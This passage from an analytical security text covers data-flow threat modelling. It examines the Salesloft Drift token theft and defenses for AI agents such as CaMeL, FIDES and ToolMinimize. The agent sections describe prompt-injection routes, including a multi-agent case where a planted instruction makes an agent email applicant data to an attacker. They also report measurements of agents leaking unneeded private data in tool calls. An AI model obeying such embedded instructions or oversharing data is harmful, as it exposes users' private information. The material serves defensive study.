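| V1 | Website visitor to Drift | Chat messages and contact details | Yes |
| V2 | Drift to the customer's Salesforce account | Leads, contacts, chat activity, meetings | Yes |
| V3 | Salesforce account to Drift | Lists of accounts | On some plans |
| V4 | Salesforce account to whoever holds the token | Any record the token can open, including support cases | No |

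The main arrow, V2, points into Salesforce, but the stolen data came out of it. For a support case, the data-exposure search starts at the customer's Salesforce account, which counts here as the customer's zone because the customer decides who may read it. None of the first three flows carries a support case out of the account, so the search stops there and the case seems to reach only one zone. When V4 is included, the search shows that the case also reaches Salesloft's zone.

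### Flows and standing access

A flow is data that moves as the system works. Standing access is a permission that stays in force whether or not anyone uses it. An arrow means that data can travel along a path, so V4 belongs on the diagram even if Drift never read a support case. An analyst could easily miss V4, just as they could miss the note-taker's error logs.

The difference can be written with two sets. Let F be the classes of data that a supplier's product reads in its ordinary work, and P the classes that its credential allows the holder to read. The unneeded access is

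P \ F,

meaning everything in P that isn't in F. Suppose, generously, that Drift needed to read every class of record that its help article mentions. At Cloudflare the stolen credential also opened user records and support cases, so P \ F contained at least those two.

If a company stops using a product but leaves the token active, F becomes empty and all of P is unneeded. This may have happened to SpyCloud, a security company. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the company as "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift, yet SpyCloud ended the token's access only after learning of the incident. SpyCloud doesn't give the date it left, so it may have been a customer until the breach. A clearer example is from 2022, when attackers stole tokens that GitHub had issued to two software services, Heroku and Travis CI. Unit 42's *A Day in the Life of a Security Defender* notes that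 many of the organisations involved no longer actively used those connections, but their permissions remained valid.

Watching network traffic doesn't solve the problem, because the connection between Drift and Salesforce ran from one cloud service to another and need not have passed through the customer's network. Flexera, which sells software for managing online services, warned that a "Drift" entry in a company's traffic-monitoring tool usually meant web activity, not an application with permission to read the company's data.

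SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains the incident with the "clean source principle", which requires everything a system depends on for its security to be as trustworthy as the system itself. Customers who thought of Drift as an approved application had in practice extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, because anyone who controlled the stored tokens could read their records. SpecterOps has an interest in this argument because it sells software that maps such access, but Salesloft's own account of the theft supports the argument.

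A password or cloud key inside a support case is also a credential, because it gives whoever reads it access to another system. An analyst should therefore follow V4 to the token's holder and then ask which other zones someone could enter using credentials in the records. CyberScoop reported in late August that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, had not seen the attackers make further use of the stolen credentials in the investigations it had under way.

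### Four columns for the credential

A crossing summary with only the usual columns could describe V2 accurately and still omit the standing access that makes it dangerous. Additional columns for the credential, its scope, its holder and its expiry would record that access. The row below, for a customer in Cloudflare's position, is printed vertically to fit the page.

| Column | Entry for Drift's access to the Salesforce account |
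|---|---|
| Data | Needed: leads, contacts, chat activity, meetings. Readable: also users and support cases |
| From | Salesforce account, the customer's zone |
| To | Drift, Salesloft's zone |
| Control | The customer's approval when it connected Drift; no limit on where the token works |
| **Credential** | OAuth access token, with a refresh token that obtains new ones |
| **Scope** | Whatever the connecting user may read |
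| **Holder** | Salesloft, in Drift's part of Amazon's cloud |
| **Expiry** | None known; the access lasts until somebody revokes it |
| Retention | Not known; the customer has to ask Salesloft |
| Evidence | Salesforce's settings for the connected application and for its user |

The scope and expiry entries are inferences. Cloudflare describes what the attacker did with the credential, not how anyone had configured it.

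Scope is the easiest entry to fill in badly, because the official name of a permission may reveal little. Salesforce's *Scope Parameter Values* advises that the scopes "refresh_token", "web" and "api" are enough for most mobile applications. Vanta, whose software connects to Salesforce, explains that "api" gives an application access to the account of the user who authorises it. A reviewer who saw only "api" in the scope column could therefore not tell whether the supplier can read support cases. That depends on the authorising user's permissions, and if that user was an administrator, the supplier may be able to read nearly everything. Vanta's help page is a good model for the entry because it lists the types of record that each feature needs.

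On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read a very small number of mailboxes in Google Workspace, its office software. Each token opened only one person's mailbox, which the customer had specifically connected to Drift. This narrower scope limited what the attackers could read, whereas Cloudflare's Salesforce token let them read the text of every support case.

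The holder column should name the company and where it keeps the credential. This entry can go out of date without any action by the customer. Between February and May 2026, for example, Salesloft announced three new subprocessors (outside companies that handle data for it) for its services, which include Drift. A customer should ask whether any of these subprocessors can use the customer's token.

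The useful date for the expiry entry is when the permission itself ends. An access token may last only hours or days, but a refresh token lets the supplier keep replacing it. Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, found that companies often treat these permissions as "set it and forget it", and recommends reviewing them regularly, as companies already do with employees' access. If a permission has no end date, the column can at least give the date of the next review.

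### Where the token works

The case of Okta, which sells login and identity software, suggests a fifth column, headed "usable from". Okta reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that the attackers tried a valid stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. The column would have read "approved addresses only" for Okta and apparently "anywhere" for Cloudflare, where the attacker logged in from rented servers.

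Other customers could have used this control, since Salesforce supports it and genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that many companies don't set such limits because doing so is slow manual work that needs help from every supplier. Okta also notes that many online services don't offer the feature.

Okta recommends a second measure, which ties a token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere. Both measures work well against this kind of theft, in which the attackers took the tokens and used them from other machines. They might not stop an intruder who ran the queries from Drift's own servers, because the requests would come from the right address and possibly from the right program.

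### How companies found out

Most of the affected companies learned of the theft from someone else. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a collection of statements from about 30 companies, lists notification or discovery dates from 22 to 28 August. By then Salesloft had revoked the tokens and the thefts from Salesforce had ended.

Cloudflare's experience shows how a company can miss a warning. In its first notice, Salesloft mentioned "a security issue" and asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but said nothing about stolen data. When Salesloft cut the connections on 20 August, Cloudflare had no sign that its own records might be involved. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on 23 August, and Cloudflare notified its affected customers on 2 September.

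Elastic, a search-software company, received no notice that it was affected. It investigated anyway because it knew it used Drift, and found that its Salesforce records were safe but that one email account had been open to the attackers through Drift Email. Okta also searched its logs without waiting for a notice. These two cases are the best evidence that a list of suppliers with access is useful, although neither company mentions a data-flow diagram, and an ordinary software inventory could have prompted the same searches.

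A company could also be exposed through another organization's connection. The security company Sophos reported in its *Advisory* (2025) that its own Salesforce accounts were not affected, but that it was still working with partners and other outside parties to understand their risk. Sophos' own crossing summary would not list a token that a partner had given to Drift.

### What a better diagram would have changed

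The table would have helped most before the attack. An analyst who wrote "readable: also support cases" beside a chat product would have had good reason to ask why. The customer could then have let Drift's user create leads and contacts but not read cases. The attackers would still have stolen some contact details, but not the passwords and keys in the support text. A company that filled in the row but left the permissions unchanged would have lost the same data.

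After the attack, the row would have helped customers work out which credentials to revoke and who had to revoke them. Salesloft invalidated the OAuth tokens centrally, but it could only advise customers who had connected Drift to other products with API keys they managed themselves to cancel each key in the other product. The credential column would have shown customers which kind of credential they used. Completeness also mattered, because Salesloft first said the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, but on 28 August Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

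If Cloudflare's summary had shown that Salesloft held a credential for the support cases, its staff might also have connected the 20 August notice with their own customers and started working out whom to warn three days earlier. They would still have had to read the logs and search the text to find out which customers had lost secrets. Three days is a modest gain, but it matters because a stolen key works until somebody replaces it.

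A customer's diagram could not have prevented the intrusion at Salesloft. The customer sees Drift as one box and has no way to draw the GitHub account or the token store behind it. That store held tokens for hundreds of companies, but each customer's diagram would have shown only its own tokens, as with the note-taker's pooled logs. In September CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or why it kept the tokens in its cloud environment. According to Salesloft's later summary of Mandiant's investigation, the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens and copied secrets and program code. Some token storage is hard to avoid, because a product that updates Salesforce while nobody is logged in must keep a credential somewhere.

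Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that from late October 2025 attackers stole and used tokens in the same way from Gainsight, another online software product that connects to Salesforce. Okta was also a Gainsight customer, and its controls again kept the attackers out. A company that had removed Drift in August and reviewed nothing else would have been just as exposed in October if it also used Gainsight.

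## Agents that choose their own data flows

Drift's token gave access to records that the product didn't need, and that extra access went unused until thieves took the token. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps by itself, usually by calling tools. Nobody decides in advance which of its permissions it will use for a given request, so it may well use its extra access in ordinary work.

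*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the usual agent loop. The model plans a step, selects a tool, runs it and adds the result to its working record. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses. Each result becomes part of the model's next input, so the text one tool returns can affect which tool the agent calls next.

### Permitted flows and fixed flows

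The note-taker's eight flows are fixed, because its code sends the same kinds of data along the same routes at every consultation. With an agent, the system permits a set of flows, and each run uses some of them.

Suppose an employee tells an office assistant every morning to deal with the new email. On Monday it only writes a summary. On Tuesday a message asks for a meeting, so it opens the calendar. On Wednesday a customer complains, and it reads the customer's record and sends a reply. A diagram drawn from any one of these runs would be accurate for that day and useless as evidence about the next. The diagram has to show the set G of all flows that the system permits. If F(r) is the set of flows in run r, the claim that a reviewer can test is

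F(r) ⊆ G for every run r.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task "data independent" if one fixed sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, but adding a meeting to the calendar if one of those emails asks for it is not. The paper classifies the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks for testing agents. Its percentages imply that 20 tasks depend on the data, 16 of them among the 37 banking and chat tasks. An analyst could therefore draw the flows of most office and travel tasks beforehand, but far fewer of the banking and chat ones.

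### Ninety paths through one process

Take an office assistant with ten tools. The diagram needs a request arrow to each tool and a response arrow back:

10 × 2 = 20 flows.

All 20 meet at the agent, which can put what it read from one tool into a request to any of the other nine. The number of ordered paths from one tool to another is

10 × 9 = 90.

An eleventh tool would add two arrows and 20 paths. The paths have no arrows of their own, so a reader of the ten-tool diagram sees only 20 harmless-looking arrows. The data-exposure search doesn't help much either. Under the cautious rule for derived data, anything the agent has read may be in every later request, so the search shows every class of data reaching every zone that any tool reaches.

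Most of the 90 paths don't matter. Suppose that three tools return sensitive data (the mailbox reader, the customer records and the staff files), and two others send data outside (the email sender and the web search). The remaining five, such as the calculator and the room-booking tool, do neither. That leaves

3 × 2 = 6 paths

that need a rule. The company in this invented example might choose these:

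| Data read from | Into an outgoing email | Into a web search |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Only to people already on the original message | Never |
| Customer records | Only to that customer, after the employee approves | Never |
| Staff files | Only to the human resources team | Never |

The six rules leave some gaps. The employee's own request can contain private facts, which makes it a fourth source and adds two paths. Data can also travel indirectly. For example, the agent might copy a line from a staff file into the note on a room booking, then read the booking later and email the line. Each of the six paths has five possible detours through one of the harmless tools, for at most 30 in all, since only tools that store something can serve as a stop. Rules attached to the data would catch these detours, which rules attached to pairs of tools miss.

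The table also covers only outgoing data. Outsiders write much of what the mailbox reader and web search return, and their text could cause an action through the email sender or room booking. These two sources and two tools add 2 × 2 = 4 paths. EchoLeak needed both this kind of path and an outgoing one.

### Trimming what each tool call reveals

An agent can expose private data without any attacker. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at a named cancer hospital. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and full street address, though the city would have been enough. The service's operator can then guess that the user has cancer.

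Li and Xu place three trust boundaries in such a system:

- Between user and agent, which they treat as trusted because the user chose to use the agent.
- Between agent and tool, which they call semi-trusted. The agent's operator selected the tool, but another organisation may run it under its own data policies, and one request can trigger 5 to 20 calls.
- Between one agent and another, where trust varies, because the user agreed only to the practices of the agent they spoke to.

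In one test of how often agents overshare, three models from 2024 handled 20 everyday requests. Between 81% and 88% of their tool calls contained at least one private item that the tool didn't need. With explicit instructions to protect privacy, the share was still 36% for GPT-4o, 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76% for Llama 3.3. Newer models may do better, but these results are a good reason not to accept a prompt instruction as the control on a trust-boundary crossing.

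Their remedy, ToolMinimize, is a program on the agent–tool boundary that rewrites each call before it reaches the tool. It finds the private items in the call, scores them, works out which ones the tool needs, and rewrites the rest. To rewrite an item, it may delete an optional field, replace a precise value with a vaguer one, substitute a dummy value, or shorten a number such as a postcode.

The score is a sum over the private items p in a call to a tool on server f:

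PC = Σ S(p) × E(f) × N(p, f).

S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E depends on who runs the server: 0.2 on the user's own device, 0.5 for the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company under contract and 1.0 for one without. N is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4, the street address 3 and the postcode 3. The service has no contract, so the total is 10. It would be 8 with a contract, and 0 if the agent sent only the city. The weights are a matter of judgement, but when Li and Xu varied them in 110 ways, the ranking of the methods they compared stayed the same.

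The test set for ToolMinimize has 90 scenarios from health care, finance, work, travel, law and personal life. Three live models produced 307 tool calls on these scenarios, and ToolMinimize cut the privacy cost by 81.2% to 92.0%, depending on the model. In a separate comparison on 60 scenarios with simulated calls, it cut the privacy cost by 73.6%, against 27.6% for ordinary software that detects personal data. A method that blocks risky calls outright reduced the privacy cost about as much as ToolMinimize but let only 3% of the tasks through.

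All 307 rewritten calls were still valid, meaning they kept every field the tool required, but a valid call doesn't guarantee that the task succeeds. When Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios end to end against mock services, 16 gave an equivalent result. The four failures were all map requests from which the software had removed the address the user wanted to find.

The reported savings also count only the private items that the software detected and leave out those it missed and sent out unchanged. In its basic form, the software found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as names and email addresses. With an added name-recognition program, it found 73.9%.

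In an optional stage, a language model judges whether each item is essential to the task. Li and Xu used GPT-4o for this stage, which raised the savings to between 85.1% and 95.6%. If an outside company runs the model, the stage adds another trust-boundary crossing, which carries the untrimmed text.

### What a research agent's searches reveal

Deep-research agents search the web over many rounds and write a report with citations. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of these agents and draws five trust boundaries.

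| Boundary | Where it runs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Between the user and the agent | The request itself may be harmful |
| B2 | Between the agent and the web | Anyone can publish a page, and the search engine decides which pages the agent sees |
| B3 | At the search service and along the route to it | Somebody can insert results, and the service sees every query |
| B4 | Between what the agent has read and what it plans next | A page can steer later searches |
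| B5 | Between the report and its readers | People or other agents may accept a wrong conclusion because it has citations |

B3 matters most for data exposure because an agent that has read private documents writes its search queries partly from them. The search company receives every query, and so may a proxy or a browser extension on the way. Luo and colleagues also describe work in which an observer who couldn't read the queries inferred details about the user from the sequence of websites and the pattern of network traffic. A logical diagram would show an arrow labelled "search query" going out and one labelled "results" coming back, and most reviewers would examine the results more closely than the query. Only four of the 34 studies examined confidentiality.

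The best evidence on queries comes from *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,001 research tasks, most of which combine public web pages with private documents from invented companies. A second language model, acting as the observer, received only the queries, in order, and tried to infer private facts from them.

In one example, the agent searches twice for material on a retailer's traffic growth in 2020, finds the answer in an internal document, and then searches for something else that involves the figure 15%. Together, the queries let the observer conclude that the retailer's online traffic grew by 15% that year, though no single query reveals it. A crossing summary based on assessing each query separately would miss this disclosure.

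Gurung and colleagues then trained a small open model in two ways and compared it with the original.

| Version of the model | Tasks fully solved | Runs that leaked a private fact | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained for task success | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained for success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for success alone made the leaks worse, partly because the model sent more queries. The version trained both to succeed and to avoid leaks also sent more queries than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of them, down from 42.9%. Telling the original model to be careful reduced the share of runs with leaks only to 25.5%.

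These figures depend on the observer. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than the usual observer, read the queries from 100 of the tasks and found leaks in 14.3% of the privacy-trained model's runs, where the usual observer found 7.3%. The test is hard in one respect, because the observer sees every query from one task and nothing else. A real search company sees many users' queries mixed together, but it may also keep them for months and link those from the same customer, which Gurung and colleagues didn't test. The retention entry for a search tool therefore matters as much as the one for a transcript store.

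B4 lies entirely inside the agent's zone, so the usual diagram wouldn't mark it as a boundary. Luo and colleagues tested it in a closed simulation with 3,520 research runs, in which some planted pages gave misleading information but contained no instructions to the agent. A filter for injected instructions therefore flagged none of these pages. The product the pages favoured came first in 16% of reports on well-covered topics and 28% on thinly covered ones. It never came first without the planted pages. Asking the agent to cross-check its sources lowered the success rate of the planted pages from 20.0% to 8.8% in a comparison on two of the models, but it also reduced correct recommendations in undisturbed runs from 100% to 86.2%.

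On a diagram that labels data with its authors, B4 is an arrow from the agent's notes to its planning step, and some of the authors are outsiders. Forbidding that arrow would stop the agent from doing research, so a reviewer can only ask how the agent weighs what it reads.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the data arrive

For agents that act on the world, researchers have built stricter designs. The best known is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

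1. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs that plan. It stores what the tools return as named variables, which the planning model never reads.
3. Where the plan needs somebody to read untrusted text, for example to summarise an email, it passes the text to another model that has no tools.
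4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and checks the security rules before each tool call.

The plan is in effect a data-flow diagram for one run, made before any outsider's text arrives. A malicious email can still affect which branch of the plan the interpreter takes, but it can't add a call that the plan doesn't contain.

The drawback is that the planner can't see the tools' answers. It must know the format of each answer in advance, and it can't change course when an answer is unexpected. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent divided among four specialist agents. With CaMeL in each agent, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had switched on no security rules, so the drop came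 from the separation alone.

They also found that the protection can fail between agents. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains an attacker's instruction. The coordinator's planner never sees the instruction, but the coordinator puts the summary in its message to a notification agent, which treats the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's planner reads the instruction and adds an email that sends the data to the attacker, even though every agent has followed CaMeL's rules.

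This is Li and Xu's agent–agent boundary, and the diagram should show two arrows across it, one for instructions and one for data. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version that enforces this separation. On 949 attack tests per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the separate channels. The separate channels lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by under one point for the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, probably as much because the attacks are old as because the model is robust.

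### FIDES: labels checked at each call

FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, gives the agent more freedom than CaMeL. It labels data by trust and permitted readers, and combines the labels in the same way as SPA, the design mentioned in the Copilot case. If Ann, Ben and Cy may read one document, and Ben, Cy and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cy may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with two rules:

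- An action with consequences, such as a payment, goes ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.
- A call that sends data out goes ahead only if everyone who will receive the data may read it.

A single untrusted email in the model's input would block nearly every later action, so FIDES hides such text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can query a second model, which has no tools, about the contents and limit the answer to yes or no. An attacker who controls the email can then influence only that one bit. If the model needs the full text, it can open the variable, but its later decisions then count as untrusted.

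In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off, and none against FIDES with its checks on. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, checks on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
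| FIDES, checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Adding the checks to an ordinary agent halves the number of tasks it completes, and hiding data in variables recovers some of the loss. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%. Some failures are intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and no label can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same folder.

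*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, argues that this comparison is unfair to the checks, because a real company would ask a person to approve each payment by an unprotected agent. The paper therefore counts the tasks that an agent finished with no approvals. With the o3-mini model, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks, the same agent with labels finished 35.5%, and FIDES finished 50.1%. A new version that tells the model what the rules are finished 59.1%. The argument is persuasive for companies that require approvals, but the earlier table is still the relevant one for those that let agents run unattended.

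### What the labels leave open

Someone has to assign the labels. This was easy in the tests, where Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no list of the fields that attacks will use, and a wrong label on a shared folder would undo the guarantee without any visible error.

Labels also spread too far. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for labels that a tool call picks up from inputs that didn't affect it. Its method estimates which inputs did affect the call and keeps only their labels. In a test on AgentDojo, it let none of 34 attack calls through. Keeping fewer labels makes the checks less disruptive, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate being right. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing methods of tracking labels also slow agents down substantially.

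FIDES stops direct flows of data, but an observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data behind those choices. An attacker's email can also spoil a summary, since the model that writes the summary reads the email. Luo and colleagues add that neither CaMeL nor FIDES can protect the direction of an agent's research, which has to depend on what the agent reads.

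A less obvious gap is that the rules can allow accidental disclosures. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if either the recipients may read it or the decision to send it was free of untrusted influence. Costa and colleagues explain that a disclosure made under trusted influence can be assumed to be intentional. The oversharing that Li and Xu measured is a counterexample. No attacker was involved and the users didn't ask for it, yet the rule would allow those calls if the agent had read nothing untrusted. For the web-search column in the office assistant's table, a company would need to require that the recipients may read the data even when the decision to send it was free of untrusted influence, and use something like ToolMinimize for what the user typed.

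### Microsoft's advice on threat modelling

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026), a general and less technical guide for designers, advises teams to examine the system as it really operates, "not the simplified version of design docs". That includes which outside sources the system takes in and on what assumptions, which tools it can call, whether it acts on its own, and where it needs human approval. The guide also treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right, which supports drawing that step as a separate process.

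Several of its recommendations limit the permitted set G. Allow lists for retrieval and outside calls make the set smaller, as does giving the agent only the access it needs. Requiring human approval for irreversible actions puts a condition on some of the remaining paths. Microsoft also wants teams to write down what the system must never do, which the word "never" marks in the table of six rules.

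Many teams rank risks by multiplying the harm of an event by its likelihood. Microsoft argues that this gives false comfort in systems with huge numbers of users, since a failure that happens once in a million interactions would happen 2,000 times a day in a system with two billion interactions a day. Microsoft would instead rank risks by harm and use likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. This is sensible for a company of Microsoft's size. A firm with 50 employees and one agent might never see the one-in-a-million event, but it should still deal with the path from staff files to the web before the path from the calculator.

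### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer first needs a list of the agent's tools, with one row per tool. Each row should show who runs the tool, whether it returns sensitive data, whether outsiders write any of what it returns, and whether it sends data out or changes anything. The list also needs the credential columns from the Drift case. Tools that only fetch web pages count as sending data out, because a web address can carry data. The list should also include other agents the agent can call, since the failure that Peters-Gill and colleagues found ran through one.

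The reviewer can use the list to work out which paths need a rule, then compare them with the supplier's table of permitted paths. How each rule is enforced matters, because code that checks every call gives much better assurance than an instruction in the prompt.

The record of actual calls shows whether the table is accurate. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* reports that agents' logs vary from rough summaries of actions to detailed traces with the content of every request. To check the table, the record has to include the tool, the data sent, the time, and whether the system allowed the call, refused it or asked a person. It should also show which earlier inputs influenced the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, notes that harm can come from what influenced an action even when the action's content looks harmless. For example, a payment to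 a familiar supplier may look normal until the record shows that an outsider's email prompted it.

A detailed log contains a copy of everything sensitive the agent has sent, so it is a data store with its own retention row and is included in the exposure search. Keeping the log in the company's own zone avoids the problem with the note-taker's error reports.

Any recorded call outside the permitted set means that the table is wrong or the control failed. A record with no such calls is only weak evidence that a path is closed, just as the 720 failed attacks on Claude Code did not rule out a small success rate, so the reviewer should also ask the supplier to attempt each forbidden call and show the refusal in the log.

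## Experiments on whether the diagrams help reviewers

The cases so far assume that a reviewer with an accurate diagram notices more than a reviewer without one. Researchers have tested this in only a few experiments, mostly with students and ordinary software. In those experiments, the diagrams helped people find facts about a system but did not help them decide whether a described threat was real.

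### Finding facts in an unfamiliar system

Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, asked 24 master's students in Hamburg to answer security questions about two open-source Java applications. Both applications consist of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. Such code is hard to survey because the connections between services are scattered over many files.

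Each student worked in two sessions, a week apart. One randomly chosen group had a diagram only in the first week, and the other group had one only in the second. Everyone had the source code and a short written description both times. The application changed between the weeks, so nobody could reuse an answer.

Besides the four basic elements, the diagrams had annotations for network ports, technologies and security mechanisms, and traceability links from each item to the lines of code that are evidence for it. A program had extracted all of this from the source code.

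| Task | Maximum | Without diagram | With diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Port number of the gateway | 1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 2. Software library behind the gateway | 1 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 3. Services that one service connects to | 2 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| 4. Whether those connections are encrypted | 2 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 5. Whether every business service checks authorisation | 2 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| 6. Service that handles authorisation | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
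| Total | 9 | 4.79 | 6.75 |

The average score was 41% higher with the diagram. If the diagram had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in 400 experiments (p = 0.0025). The students took 35 minutes with the diagram and 34 without it.

About 70% of the gain came from tasks 3 and 4, which both concern connections between services. To answer task 3 from the code of the first application, a student had to recognise three ways Java programs open a connection. With the diagram, the student only had to find one box and read the arrows that left it. An analyst repeats this step many times in a data-exposure search, so the task 3 result is the most encouraging one for the uses described in earlier sections. Task 3 was also the only task whose improvement was statistically significant by itself. In tasks 2 and 6 the gain amounts to one student out of 24.

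The analysis has two weaknesses. First, Schneider and colleagues used a statistical test for independent groups, although every student appears in both conditions. They should have used a test for paired scores, which would probably have found a difference too, because such tests are usually more sensitive when each person's two scores are related. Second, they prepared the reference answers partly from the diagrams they gave the students. To limit the effect of this, they confirmed the answers against technical documentation and checked by hand every response that didn't match.

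### Evidence for the answers

The students also had to cite code that supported each answer, and the diagram made no clear difference to their scores for this evidence. The average was 2.71 out of 9 with the diagram and 3.08 without it (p = 0.52). This is a serious gap for assurance, because a reviewer who gives the right answer but cannot point to the evidence adds little to the supplier's own claims.

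The traceability links should have closed the gap, but students reported using them for only 43 of their 144 answers, compared with 88 for the diagram. Students who used the links in at least four of the six tasks had evidence scores 315% higher than the others. With 43 uses in all, at most ten students can have used the links that often.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that the links improved the evidence. That is likely, but the students chose whether to open the links, so the comparison isn't randomised. More careful students may have opened them more often and would perhaps have cited better evidence anyway. The grading also favoured the links, since the graders used the linked lines of code as their reference solution. A fair test would give the links to a random half of the students.

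Students who often relied on the diagram had evidence scores 20% lower than those who relied on it less. This comparison has the same weakness, but it fits the plausible worry that some readers treat the diagram as proof. Several students also found the links awkward to follow, and one asked for clickable ones, which a supplier could easily provide in the evidence column of a crossing summary.

### Showing that a safeguard is absent

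In Task 4, participants had to say whether certain connections were encrypted, and the right answer was always no. The diagram raised the score by 60%, but hardly anyone could support their answer with evidence. Schneider and colleagues report the average evidence scores inconsistently, though all are close to zero. One passage gives 0.29 out of 2 without the diagram and 0.13 with it, and another gives 0.042 in both conditions.

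The difficulty is partly logical. Let L be the set of places where a safeguard could be, and let s(l) mean that it is at place l. The safeguard is present if

s(l) holds for at least one l in L,

and absent if

s(l) holds for no l in L.

One line of code can prove that a control is present, but to prove that it is absent, a reviewer needs a complete list of the places where it could be set up and a negative result for each. Encryption between two services, for example, might be set up in the calling service, the receiving service, a shared library, or the platform that hosts both services. A reviewer who has searched only the application's code has covered the first three places but can't rule out the platform.

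A traceability link can't show that a safeguard is missing, because it needs something to point to. The diagrams in the experiment had no "encrypted" annotation beside the connections, which a reader might take to mean either that the connections weren't encrypted or that nobody had checked. Schneider and colleagues consider this the hardest problem they found, because the analyst has to decide which of many possible safeguards to look for, prove that they are absent, and find a way to show the result.

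A crossing summary can handle the last part fairly simply by separating "none found" from "not checked". A "none found" entry should list the places searched and the date. For the invented note-taker's error reports, the control entry "no limit on content" would then list the logging settings somebody had read, so a later reviewer could see which settings they had not read.

Sometimes a reviewer can replace a claim that something is missing with one that is easier to check. For example, if an engineer records the traffic on a connection and can read it as plain text, the recording shows that the connection isn't encrypted, and nobody has to search the code.

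The same reasoning applies to a claim that data never reaches some zone, because that is a claim that a flow is absent. For the note-taker, L would include every program at the supplier that can open an outside connection, and few suppliers could list them all with confidence. A firewall rule that lets the supplier's servers connect only to the practice and the model provider would be better evidence, because it is one setting that a reviewer can inspect and test. However, it would not show what the model provider does with the text afterwards.

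### Judging whether a threat is real

A STRIDE analysis produces a long list of possible threats, and someone then has to decide which are real. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) planned an experiment on this step in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*. The paper is a registered report, a study plan that other researchers review before the main data collection.

Participants read descriptions of two common software tasks, updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying a program on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. For each task they judged ten threats, five real and five bogus. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four groups, which had a data-flow diagram, advice from ChatGPT, both, or neither.

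Mbaka and Tuma ran a pilot with 41 master's students after four and a half hours of training. The last column below shows how many threats students judged correctly, by accepting real ones or rejecting bogus ones. Guessing would give an average of 10.

| Group | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
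| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The students with the most material did little better than guessing. ChatGPT's advice led students to accept more threats of both kinds, and every student who had the advice accepted its first answer. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the figures are weak evidence about the advice a current model would give. Students may well accept a better model's first answer too.

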